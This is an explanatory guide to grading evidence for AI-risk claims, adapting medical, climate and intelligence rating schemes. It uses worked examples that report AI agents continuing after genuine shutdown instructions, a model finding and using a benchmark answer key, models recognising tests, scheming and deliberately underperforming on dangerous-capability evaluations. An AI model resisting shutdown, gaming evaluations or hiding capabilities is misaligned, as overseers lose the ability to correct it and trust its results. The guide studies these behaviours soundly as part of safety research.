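# How to grade the strength of evidence behind claims about AI risk

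## What it means to grade evidence, and how to state a claim so that it can be graded

Grading evidence means judging how well the available evidence supports a stated claim, and putting that judgment on a scale that other people can read and check. Several fields do this formally. Medical guideline panels use a system called GRADE, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses a matrix of evidence and agreement, and intelligence services rate their sources. Research on AI risk, which covers misuse of AI systems, their malfunctions and their wider effects on society, has no such shared scale.

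The evidence on AI risk is unusually mixed. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes robust evidence for some risks, such as harm from AI-generated media. For risks that may come from future abilities, the evidence consists of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. Governments therefore face what the report calls the evidence dilemma. If they act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed. Grading the evidence does not remove this dilemma, but it lets decision-makers know how strong the evidence is.

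An assessor grades a body of evidence, meaning all the studies and other material that bear on one claim. Much of the work is clarifying the claim before reading any studies, because nobody can judge how well evidence supports a claim that could mean several different things.

### Likelihood, severity and strength of evidence

Someone who says that AI poses a serious biological risk may mean that an attack is likely, that an attack would kill many people, or that good studies support the concern. These are judgments of likelihood, severity and strength of evidence, and any one can be high while the others are low.

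The asteroid 2024 YR4, an example from outside AI, shows how weak evidence can point to a comparatively large probability that stronger evidence later reduces, while the severity stays the same. Astronomers spotted the asteroid in December 2024. According to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025), on 18 February 2025 the agency put the chance of its hitting the Earth in December 2032 at 3.1%, the highest figure NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. Another night of observation cut the figure to 1.5%, and further data soon brought it down to 0.004%. The estimates changed the probability of an impact but not its severity. The asteroid was still about 60 metres across, and a hit on a city would have released a force comparable to several atomic bombs, according to Scientific American's *Notorious asteroid 2024 YR4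 won't crash into the moon after all* (2026).

The 3.1% estimate was reasonable given the data available at the time. Early observations leave a wide region through which the asteroid might pass. CBS News' *Odds of asteroid YR4 2024 hitting Earth in 2032* explains that the Earth fills a larger share of that region as the region shrinks. Suppose the region is a line a hundred Earths long, with the Earth somewhere on it and every position equally likely. The chance of a hit is 1%. If better data shorten the line to thirty Earths, the chance rises above 3%, though nothing about the asteroid has changed. If more data then shorten the line so that it no longer includes the Earth, the chance drops to almost zero. On this view, the less an estimate could still move, the stronger the evidence behind it.

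Weak evidence for a risk does not mean that the harm probably won't happen, as the example shows. The early data on YR4 were thin, but a 3% chance that an asteroid able to devastate a city would hit the Earth still justified a lot of telescope time. The analogy with AI is limited, because astronomers have a well-tested theory of orbits that lets them calculate a probability from observations. No comparable theory lets researchers calculate a probability of catastrophe from a set of experiments on chatbots, so a percentage attached to an AI risk may have far less support than the 3.1% did.

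### The kinds of evidence

A peer-reviewed paper has passed a check by independent specialists and been accepted by a journal or conference. A preprint is a paper posted before that check, or without it. A system card is a company's report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards, usually published at release. For instance, the system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 reports that the model's text expressed some awareness of being tested in roughly 9% of transcripts from one evaluation. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) sets this figure beside similar findings from other companies.

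A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that reading the score as a measurement of ability, as people often do, is an inference, because it assumes some theory of what it means to be able to do the task. An uplift study is an experiment that compares how people do a task with AI and with a baseline such as internet search.

Incident reports describe particular events, in ordinary use or in testing. For example, in March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 guessed which web-research benchmark it was working through, found the answer key and used it. Expert judgment comes from surveys, forecasts and panels. Theoretical arguments derive a risk from premises about how capable systems work, often without observing those systems. Research on employment also uses statistical studies of records such as payrolls.

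This list classifies evidence both by where it appeared and by how it was produced. A single document can be both a preprint and an uplift study, and an assessor needs to record both facts because they bear on different doubts. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) classifies evidence only by how it was produced. A safety case is an organised argument that a system is safe enough to use, and the paper divides the evidence for one into seven categories: empirical, comparative, risk-based, expert-derived, formal, operational and mechanistic.

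### Four types of claim

An existence claim is a claim that something can happen. A frequency claim is about how often it happens, a causal claim is about what causes it, and a forecast claim is about what will happen. A single study can be strong evidence for one of these and weak evidence for another.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), for example, tested how AI agents respond to a request to shut down. Agents are models that carry out multi-step tasks by using tools. The researchers took recordings of agents working on programming tasks, cut each one off at ten different points, inserted the request, and logged what a model did next. The model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request was genuine. The researchers ran 63,000 tests, covering seven models, 150 tasks or recorded sessions from three collections, ten cut-off points, and six wordings of the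 request.

No model complied in every scenario. This is strong evidence for the existence claim that leading models sometimes carry on after a genuine instruction to stop, though a handful of well-documented cases would nearly have been enough. Across the three collections of tests, models failed to comply 0.8%, 1.4% and 3.6% of the time. Qwen 3.8 27B's rate rose from 0.9% on one collection to 11.7% on another. When Biyani and colleagues ran a smaller set of tests without the signature check, Claude Fable 5's rate rose from 0% to 23% on the same collection of tasks. Because the rate depends so heavily on the set-up, these figures are good measurements of how often models disobey in these tests but poor evidence of how often they disobey in ordinary use.

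Models that can tell they are being tested make this worse. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe how each type of claim is affected when a model behaves differently in tests and in real use. Existence claims still hold, but only for the test conditions. Frequency claims become weaker. Claims that a rate stays below a safe limit can be false even when the test seemed to confirm them. In their worked example, a model schemes (works covertly against its instructions) in 5% of test runs, and its developer concludes that the rate in use is below 10%. If other evidence indicates that the test setting suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the true rate in use is 25%.

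Describing a change is also different from identifying its cause. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen analysed payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Their headline figure is that employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with employment of young workers in the less-exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81).

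The finding is solid as a description of these firms but much weaker as evidence that AI caused the gap, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge. A causal reading is supported by the fact that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked and is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. However, the gap shrinks once the analysis controls for education, some of the divergence predates ChatGPT, and national surveys show a less pronounced pattern.

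Forecasts go furthest beyond the evidence. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, examines a three-step argument: some current systems resist shutdown in some situations; without substantial intervention, some future systems will too; and some of those will resist when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. He thinks few people will contest the first two steps, but he doubts the third, partly because the leading study he examined used only one kind of task and none in which the model could do significant harm. Later tests by Biyani and colleagues partly address the reliance on one kind of task, but not the low stakes, because their agents were still fixing software.

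### A template for a gradable claim

Medicine has long used a model called PICO to make questions answerable. The letters stand for patients or population, intervention, comparison and outcome. According to *Evidence-Based Medicine and Good Clinical Practice in Research*, PICO is the most widely used model of its kind. *How to Ask the Right Question and Find the Right Answer*, a guide for kidney specialists, adds that how a question is framed determines its type, and the type determines which study design can answer it.

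*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) proposes a similar method for AI evaluation. Each study, and each claim drawn from it, gets five fields: the object evaluated, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. Filling them in reveals differences between results that are described with the same word. In one invented example, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the test supplies the source texts, and lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in memos from a product that looks up cases. Both results are about "legal tasks", but a fifth of the finished memos could still omit the controlling case, because the benchmark didn't test the lookup and the lawyers checked only for fabricated citations.

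Combining Reynolds's fields, which lack a comparison, with PICO, which lacks a date, gives a template with six slots: which system, used by whom, compared with what, with what outcome, under which conditions, and by when. The table applies the template to four example claims, chosen because they differ in type and have very different bodies of evidence.

| | Biology claim | Shutdown claim | Jobs claim | Power-seeking claim |
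|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday wording | Current models help novices do laboratory work relevant to biological weapons | Models sometimes disobey instructions to avoid being shut down | AI has reduced employment of young workers in exposed occupations | Future systems trained by current methods would seek power against their developers' wishes |
| Type | Causal | Existence | Causal | Forecast |
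| Which system | Leading general-purpose models on release in late 2026 | Leading models of 2025 and 2026, running as agents | Generative AI tools on the market since November 2022 | Systems well beyond today's in ability, trained by today's methods |
| Used by whom | People with little laboratory experience and no expert help | Anyone with authority over the agent | Employers in the United States | Organisations that give them long tasks and wide access |
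| Compared with what | Similar people with the internet but no AI | Full compliance with the instruction | Employment of the same group had generative AI not spread | The conduct their developers intended |
| Outcome | A larger share complete the hands-on steps of producing a virus | The agent carries on, or blocks the shutdown | Fewer workers aged 22 to 25 in work | The system gains or keeps resources, access or influence that its developers have not allowed |
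| Conditions | Equipped laboratory, several weeks, safeguards off | The instruction is clear and genuine | Occupations most exposed to AI | No major advance in safety methods |
| By when | December 2026 | December 2026 | June 2026 | End of 2035 |

A different slot matters most for each claim, and for the biology claim it is the outcome. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 novices in a real laboratory over eight weeks, and 5.2% of those with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, against 6.6% of those without. The two studies measured different outcomes, since Zhang's participants answered problems on a computer and those of Hong and colleagues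 had to keep cells alive. The claim that "AI helps novices with biology" doesn't specify an outcome, so anyone grading it would have to treat the results as contradictory. The claim in the table is about laboratory work, so the laboratory trial bears on it directly and the computer tasks only indirectly.

The date matters here too. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, and a claim about "current" models changes its meaning with every release. Safeguards also matter. The models in the trial ran without the filters that companies use to block dangerous requests, so a claim about what a member of the public can get from a filtered product would need other evidence.

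The everyday wording of the shutdown claim, "disobey instructions to avoid being shut down", suggests that the model acts in order to stay running. This adds a causal claim to an existence claim, so the version in the table leaves the motive out. On one collection of tasks in the tests by Biyani and colleagues, 39% of the disobedient responses described the request as suspicious and 22% put the task first, but the researchers caution that such labels do not establish what drove the model. In recorded sessions with real developers, the wording that drew the most disobedience was a plain request to stop work that didn't mention terminating anything. That fits persistence with the task at least as well as it fits self-preservation. An assessor who wants to grade the motive should state it as a separate claim and look for experiments that compare a shutdown with an equally disruptive interruption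 that leaves the model running.

The weak point of the jobs claim is its comparison. The claim requires comparing the actual world with one in which generative AI did not spread, which nobody can observe. Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead compare young workers in occupations exposed to AI with young workers in other occupations, who may differ in education and many other ways. Writing down both comparisons lets readers see how much they differ.

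The power-seeking claim is the hardest to fit into the template. Its everyday wording has no date, and although the claim needs one, the table's choice of 2035 is arbitrary. The claim is also conditional, so if nobody has built such systems by then, events will have neither confirmed nor refuted it. The usual argument for it appeals to instrumental convergence, the idea that some things, such as staying in operation or acquiring resources, help with almost any goal, so systems with very different goals would all pursue them. Thorstad, who discusses the part about staying in operation, objects that a system may have many goals at once, including respect for what people want. Even if survival serves one of those goals, it may not serve the whole set. On this view, "systems trained by today's methods" is not specific enough for its slot in the template, because so much depends on what goals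 those methods produce.

### A ladder from evidence to wording

After stating a claim, a writer still has to decide how strongly to assert it. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026), a preprint from June 2026, tries to tie wording to evidence. It covers scientific findings made with the help of AI rather than the risks of AI, but both have the same problem, which is that a result supports a modest statement while the abstract, title or press release contains a bolder one. Li breaks a claim into the hypothesis, its strength, its boundary (the setting in which it is meant to hold) and its status, such as "possible", "supported" or "demonstrated". Li then sets out a ladder of seven levels of wording, each paired with the evidence it requires.

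| Level | What the author may say | What evidence that takes |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | AI has suggested a possible mechanism or candidate | The idea is plausible and fits the literature |
| L1 | A model or simulation supports it | Computational tests against baselines, with checks for leaked data |
| L2 | Results in this experimental system support it | A controlled experiment with proper statistics |
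| L3 | Independent data or experiments support it | Another laboratory, group of subjects or dataset |
| L4 | The mechanism holds up under intervention | Deliberate changes to the suspected cause, with negative controls |
| L5 | The regularity holds across conditions, within stated limits | Replication in many contexts |
| L6 | The finding can support a practical use | Proof of safety and efficacy, and outside validation |

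An author whose claim goes beyond the evidence can collect more evidence, weaken the claim or narrow its scope. Li's example is A-Lab, a robotic laboratory widely credited with discovering 43 new materials. On Li's reading, the evidence supports the claim that the laboratory ran an automated workflow for making and characterising target compounds. The claim that the compounds were new depends on corrected identifications, searches of existing databases and independent review.

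Li also separates the literal claim from the implied one, and the two differ in many cases in AI risk research. The payroll study is a mild example. Its text describes the findings as descriptive, but its subtitle refers to facts about the "Employment Effects of Artificial Intelligence". An assessor has to decide which claim to grade and state that choice.

Li calls the ladder a reporting template and leaves each field to set its own thresholds, and the example claims show that this would take considerable work. Evidence can meet a higher rung before a lower one. A randomised trial such as that of Hong and colleagues tests a cause by intervention (L4) before any other laboratory has repeated it (L3). Existence claims don't need the higher rungs, because once a sound experiment has shown an agent ignoring a genuine instruction to stop, replication in many contexts mostly measures how often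 this happens. The ladder also has no rung for forecasts. Experiments on today's models can support the power-seeking claim at L2 or L3, but the ladder gives no way to judge how much of that support carries over to systems that do not yet exist.

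## Rating the source: preprints, company statements and the standards of intelligence analysis

Li's ladder matches wording to evidence, but it relies on the evidence being reported accurately. Someone grading a claim about AI risk often has only a preprint, or a statement from the company that built the model. Intelligence analysts have long worked with unchecked reports and have a routine for deciding how much weight to give each one.

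### The Admiralty code

The routine is called the Admiralty code, after the department that once ran Britain's Royal Navy. An analyst gives each report a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of the information. NATO's *AJP-2.1*, the alliance's doctrine on intelligence procedures, uses these terms:

| Rank | Source | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Best | A: completely reliable | 1: completely credible |
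| Second | B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| Third | C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| Fourth | D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| Worst | E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| No basis for a judgment | F | 6 |

The analyst first rates the source with a letter. *Intelligence source and information reliability* reproduces the US Army's definitions, in which a B source leaves minor doubts and has a history of mostly valid information, while an E source has a history of invalid information, so the letter largely reflects the source's track record. NATO also asks whether the source was in a position to know, since even an honest source may not have been. The analyst then rates the information with a number, based on whether it makes sense and fits what else is known. The Army reserves a 1 for information that independent sources have also confirmed. A probably true report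 from a usually reliable source gets B2.

F and 6 mean that the analyst has no basis for a judgment, so they are not the worst marks. A new informant gets an F even if their report later proves correct.

NATO tells analysts to judge a source's reliability and the information's credibility separately, so that neither rating influences the other. A source's reliability doesn't settle whether a particular report is true. If a company that has always reported its test results honestly now claims an ability that every outside test contradicts, the claim is a B4. An anonymous post with instructions that let anyone reproduce a model's bad behaviour could be an F1, and marking it down because nobody knows the author would discard good evidence. In a related scheme, the College of Policing has British police officers grade information partly by how the source came to know it. This would help with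 AI companies too, where one employee may have run a test and another only heard about it.

Irwin and Mandel (2019), in *Improving Information Evaluation for Intelligence Production*, criticise the code for its vague terms. It doesn't define how often a "usually reliable" source has to be right, so one analyst may mean 60% of the time and another 90%. Many reports reportedly end up as B2, and they suggest this is because the rating makes the information sound useful without exposing the analyst to blame for overconfidence. They argue that the code hides subjective judgment instead of guiding it. They propose that analysts state a numerical probability that the information is accurate, work more closely with the people who collected it, and revise the rating as new information arrives.

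Numerical ratings are useful because they can be shown to be wrong. If an analyst rates a hundred reports as 80% likely to be accurate, about eighty should prove accurate, but no number of errors could show that a B2 rating was mistaken. The British intelligence community prefers words for its own judgments because a figure such as 55% looks more precise than the evidence behind it. Giving a range of probabilities would address much of that concern.

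The letter is also hard to assign in AI research. Many of the groups that test models for dangerous behaviour are new, and other researchers have rechecked little of their work, so the correct letter is often F, meaning that reliability cannot be judged. In practice, graders have to rely mostly on the number.

### Analytic confidence

The Admiralty code rates one report at a time. The United States later introduced rules for finished assessments, after the notorious failure of its October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. According to the National Intelligence University, that estimate was among those that used the language of confidence without explaining it. In 2004 Congress ordered evaluators to check whether intelligence reports express uncertainty properly. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American agencies, turned this requirement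 into Intelligence Community Directive 203 in 2007.

The current directive, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, including each source's access, expertise, motives and possible bias, the age of the information, and any chance of deception. Analysts must also separate information from assumptions and consider other explanations. If a judgment depends heavily on one assumption, they must say what would change their minds.

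The directive distinguishes likelihood from confidence, much as the first section separated likelihood from strength of evidence. Confidence depends on the basis for the judgment, including the logic, the quantity and quality of the sources, and how well the analysts understand the topic. The directive bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. Someone who reads "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" may remember only "high" or only "unlikely". An analyst would instead write that an attack is unlikely, then explain in a separate sentence how good the evidence is.

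ODNI's companion Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, tells analysts to cite the most original source that has the information in usable form and to describe anything about a source that affects its quality. It also strongly encourages a short statement on the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole, which ones matter most, and which meaningfully corroborate or contradict each other. Few documents about AI risk contain such a statement, though it would take only a paragraph.

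Britain's intelligence assessors rate their confidence as high, moderate or low. *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), guidance from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), lists three criteria for the rating: the information base, the rigour of the analysis, and the complexity and volatility of the topic. Assessors also write a statement explaining where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, if possible, how to reduce it. PHIA also uses confidence to indicate how easily a judgment could change, and the asteroid estimates differed in this respect.

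The British criteria separate the four example claims fairly well, although PHIA publishes no weights for combining them:

- The shutdown claim deserves high confidence. The tests by Biyani and colleagues cover seven models, and later models cannot undo the fact that models of 2025 and 2026 sometimes carried on.
- The jobs claim deserves moderate confidence at most, because the payroll records are extensive but the comparison between occupations is weak.
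- The biology claim gets a low rating. The only laboratory trial among the evidence so far tested models from mid-2025, and the claim is about models released more than a year later.
- The power-seeking claim is low on all three criteria.

Anyone borrowing the probability terms should say which country's scale they are using, because a 40% chance is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one.

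### What peer review adds

Peer reviewers judge whether a paper's methods support its conclusions, but they rarely rerun the experiments. Comparing preprints with the versions that journals later publish is one way to find out what peer review adds.

*Tracking Changes between Preprint Posting and Journal Publication during a Pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) compared biomedical preprints with the versions journals had published by the end of April 2020, checking figures, tables and abstracts by software and by hand. The conclusions in the abstract changed in 17.2% of papers on COVID-19 and 7.2% of the others, and most of those changes did not alter the paper's overall message. *Comparing Quality of Reporting between Preprints and Peer-Reviewed Articles in the Biomedical Literature* (Carneiro and colleagues, 2020) scored papers against a checklist of details that a paper ought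 to report. Journal articles reported 5.0 percentage points more of the items than a separate sample of preprints. The gap between preprints and their own published versions was 4.7 points.

Both results suggest that peer review changes papers only a little, but comparing preprints with their published versions misses any paper that was never published because reviewers found a fatal error. Although Carneiro's separate samples partly avoid this problem, the study measured quality of reporting, and a paper can report every detail of a bad experiment. Both studies also concern biomedicine, while AI researchers mostly publish at conferences, where reviewers work to tight deadlines.

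The organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tested how consistently its reviewers select papers by sending about a tenth of the 2021 submissions to two separate committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed about whether to accept 23% of these papers. If the disagreements split evenly, then of every hundred papers reviewed, each committee accepted about 11 or 12 that the other rejected. Since roughly a quarter of papers were accepted, that is nearly half of each committee's list. Reviewers also reject sound papers for being dull or too similar to earlier work, so a rejection may have nothing to do with errors.

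Acceptance at a conference is modest evidence of an AI paper's quality, and the lack of it is a poor reason to mark a study down by a whole grade. An assessor can learn more by checking a few things directly.

Published code and data let other people look for mistakes. For instance, an assessor can read a sample of the transcripts from a shutdown experiment and check whether the responses labelled as disobedience were in fact disobedient. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used confidential payroll records, so most outsiders cannot rerun their analysis. The best available check is to compare the results with a different dataset, such as the national surveys.

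A preregistration is a public plan, filed before the data come in, for what researchers will measure and how they will analyse it. It matters most when a study could report several outcomes. A laboratory trial might measure success on single tasks, success on the whole sequence, or the time people took, and with enough outcomes one will probably favour AI by chance. The plan shows which outcome the researchers chose in advance.

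Replication by another team is worth more than any of these, as long as the team builds its own test. Running the same code again will repeat any mistake in it. Named authors also help, though less, because readers can look up their expertise, their earlier work and who pays them. System cards and company statements often do badly on all these checks, because a company may publish a score without the prompts that produced it and later withdraw the model.

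### The cryptography announcement

Sometimes none of these checks is possible. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, because publishing them could help attackers.

The public had first heard of the discoveries three days earlier. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other American bodies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography now in use. The three bodies did not name the companies. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reported that Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told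 journalists on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid. His confirmation came before the companies' own statement.

The American report of 2 December rates about B2. The agencies had received the companies' disclosures and have the expertise to understand them. Some readers would prefer a C because, as *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) points out, much of the cryptography community distrusts the NSA. The information was plausible, but nobody outside the small group with access could check it. The lack of objections was not reassuring either, because, as Soghoian understands it, the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy and would stay silent whether or not they had doubts.

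Whitehouse's confirmation establishes the discovery and raises the number to 1. It is more than a repeat of what the NCSC had learned from its American partner through classified channels, because he gave a verdict on whether the discovery was valid. A second group of specialists can check a mathematical weakness for itself once it has the details, which it could not do with a spy's account of a meeting. He did not describe the NCSC's checks, but a national cryptographic authority had put its reputation behind a technical judgment. The letter stays at B because one confirmed report adds only one entry to a source's record.

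The companies' statement contains several claims, and the confirmation does not cover them all.

| Claim | Source | Without the NCSC's confirmation | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography now in use has newly discovered weaknesses | US agencies | B2 | B1 |
| The same claim | Anthropic and OpenAI | B2 | B1 |
| The two companies made their discoveries separately | Anthropic and OpenAI | B2 | B2 |
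| The public faces no immediate threat | Anthropic and OpenAI | B2 | B2 |
| AI is close to settling P versus NP | Rumour | F6 | F6 |

The companies get a B because they have complete access to their own results, although they also gain commercially from news of what their models can do. Whitehouse agreed with them about the immediate threat, but the claim depends partly on whether anyone else has found the same weaknesses, and Anthropic itself notes that laboratories outside the United States are doing research too. The last row is a rumour, which *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes as circulating the week before. P versus NP asks whether every problem whose solution a computer can check quickly is also one that it can solve quickly. A proof that the answer is yes could undermine much of modern cryptography, but a confirmed weakness in particular algorithms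 is not evidence that such a proof is near.

Anyone who rated these claims by publisher alone that week would have misjudged one of them. On 30 November Anthropic had published a different result, a theoretical attack on the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Independent cryptographers could read that paper, and they concluded that the attack was impractical. Whitehouse said the discovery he was confirming was "not in the same ballpark". Readers who trusted Anthropic's name would have worried too much about the first result, and readers who dismissed company claims as marketing would have missed the second. Outside experts told Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. This reassurance did not contradict the discovery, because a weakness can make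 an attack easier without making it practical.

The other common error is to count repeats as corroboration. By 6 December a reader could find the joint statement on the Anthropic and OpenAI websites, and reports of it by Caputo and colleagues, by Ma (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, and by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. These five pages count as one source on whether the weaknesses exist. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* reported on 2 December that eight technology companies had endorsed a faster move to the new standards. This adds little evidence, because the endorsement does not show that the companies checked the discovery, and two of the eight were Anthropic and OpenAI.

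A useful test is whether a document would have read differently if the original claim had been false. Journalists would have quoted the statement either way, but the NCSC had a chance to find the mistake. Figures from system cards are also repeated without being measured again. The figure for Claude Opus 4.7's awareness of being tested appears in both Anthropic's system card and the paper by Vishwarupe and colleagues, but only Anthropic measured it.

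## Checking a study for bias and conflicts of interest

An assessor who traces the Claude Opus 4.7 figure back to Anthropic knows who measured it, but not whether they measured it well. Honest and capable people can run a study that gives the wrong answer. Medical researchers call this danger the risk of bias, meaning the chance that a study's design, conduct or reporting pushed its result away from the truth. A larger study reduces the effect of luck but not bias.

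### Randomised trials

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, so the groups are alike on average at the start. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, checks these trials with a tool called RoB 2. The assessor judges one result at a time, because different results from the same trial can carry different risks of bias (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2024, *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial*). The tool covers five domains of bias, and the last column of the table shows how each kind could arise in a trial that compares novices working in a laboratory with and without AI.

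| Domain | What the assessor looks for | Example in a trial of AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | Signs that staff could foresee or influence who went into which group | Recruiters steer stronger applicants into the AI group |
| Deviations from the intended treatment | Changes in behaviour that the trial itself caused | People in the internet group use a chatbot at home |
| Missing outcomes | Reasons to think that people who left would have done better or worse | Struggling novices quit, and more of them quit one group |
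| Measurement | Scoring that depends on knowing who had the treatment | A judge who knows who had AI passes a borderline attempt |
| Selection of the reported result | Several measurements or analyses, with only the best one published | The paper features the one task on which AI helped |

For each domain, the assessor answers a set of signalling questions, such as whether the people scoring the outcome knew which intervention each participant had received. The answers are yes, probably yes, probably no, no, or no information. An algorithm turns them into a proposed judgment of low risk, some concerns or high risk, which the assessor can override with a written reason. The overall judgment is the worst one from any domain, though some concerns in several domains can add up to high risk. Cochrane requires at least two people to make the assessment independently.

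When a question about a study concerns something that researchers are expected to report, such as how many people dropped out, an answer of "no information" is a reason for concern. When the question is whether there is evidence of a problem, the same answer means that there is no such evidence, so it doesn't count against the paper.

The participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues must have known whether they had an AI model. That alone doesn't worsen a trial's rating under RoB 2. It would matter if members of the internet group used a chatbot from elsewhere because they felt unlucky, since that would hide a real benefit of AI. It would also matter if the scoring depended on opinion. A laboratory test of whether cells survived leaves less room for opinion than a supervisor's assessment of someone's technique.

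Missing data can distort a result more when the outcome being counted is rare. Higgins and colleagues give the example of a group of 1,000 patients in which 18 of the 900 with known outcomes died, or 2%. If 20 of the 100 missing patients also died, the true rate is 3.8%. In the laboratory trial, the published percentages imply that roughly four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks, assuming the groups were about equal in size. Two unrecorded successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

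The assessor also has to decide which effect the claim is about. Comparing everyone who was offered AI with everyone who wasn't measures the effect of access. An attacker would presumably use the model as much as possible, so the effect of heavy use may matter more. But looking only at the heavy users gives a biased answer, because they may have been more diligent than the other participants or struggled more with the task.

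### Studies without randomisation

Nobody can randomly assign generative AI to half of the American economy, so the jobs claim needs a different tool. Sterne, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *The Risk Of Bias In Non-randomized Studies*, set out the current version of ROBINS-I. The assessor starts by describing a target trial, an imaginary randomised trial of the same question, which need not be ethical or feasible. The assessor then checks the real study for bias in six domains:

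- confounding, where some other factor influences both who gets the treatment and the outcome;
- classification of who got the treatment;
- selection of participants;
- missing data;
- measurement of the outcome;
- selection of the reported result.

The ratings for risk of bias are low, moderate, serious and critical. Reviewers should generally leave out a result at critical risk. Even the best rating for confounding has a caveat, because a study without randomisation can never rule confounding out.

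The tool is meant for studies that follow participants over time, so it doesn't fit whole occupations well, but it still helps locate the weak points in the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. The target trial would give generative AI to a random set of occupations in November 2022, withhold it from the rest, and count young workers in June 2026. Compared with that trial, the study's main problem is confounding. The influence of education and the divergence before ChatGPT suggest that the 19% figure overstates the effect of AI.

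Classification may bias the figure the other way. The study sorts workers by how exposed their occupation is to AI, not by whether their employer used it. If some employers in exposed occupations never adopted AI while others elsewhere did, the two groups differ less in their use of AI than the classification implies, and the comparison understates the effect. Nobody knows the size of either bias, so we can't assume they cancel out. Measurement is a smaller worry, since payroll records don't depend on anyone's opinion about AI. If a reader takes the result as an effect of AI, "serious" seems a fair rating for confounding.

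### A checklist for AI evaluations

Most AI evaluations score one model, or record how often it does something, without a comparison group, so the questions about randomisation mostly don't apply. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* points out that developers discover a model's abilities after training and often have no stable ground truth to test against. An assessor therefore often can't check a score against the right answer and has to look for faults in how the testers produced it.

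| Fault | What to ask | Usual direction of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | Did the testers try good prompts, tools and repeated attempts? | Ability looks too low |
| Test items in the training data | Could the model have seen the questions or answers? | Ability looks too high |
| Poor construct validity | Does success on the test require the ability named in the claim? | Either way |
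| Test recognition | Does the model behave differently when a task looks artificial? | Misbehaviour usually looks too rare |
| Unreliable grader | How often does the grader agree with careful human readers? | Either way, though rare behaviour tends to look too common |
| Missing runs | Did the testers drop crashes, timeouts or refusals? | Depends on which runs they dropped |
| Selective reporting | Did the testers choose results after seeing them? | Towards what the publisher wanted |

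Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's best performance. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task on 10% of attempts, each independent of the others. One attempt will usually fail, but twenty will produce at least one success 88% of the time. A determined attacker will make the extra attempts, so a test that allows only one understates the danger. Developers have more commercial reason to elicit well when they measure useful abilities than when they measure dangerous ones, so an assessor can compare the effort they put into each.

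A model scores higher on a benchmark if its training data included the test items. For example, a model that can solve 60% of the problems unaided and has memorised the answers to a random fifth of them will score about 68%. A model can also get the answers during the test, as Claude Opus 4.6 did when it found the answer key.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its name suggests. Jo and Wilson raise this issue about benchmarks. Zhang's computer-based tasks, for example, may be a good test of answering biology problems but a poor test of laboratory skill. A benchmark of "self-preservation" that counts every failure to stop would overstate self-preservation, because it would include agents that were only finishing their task.

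A model that recognises tests may behave better in them than in ordinary use, as in the worked example by Vishwarupe and colleagues. It might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous ability. Either behaviour makes the model look safer than it is, and repeating the same kind of test won't reveal the problem.

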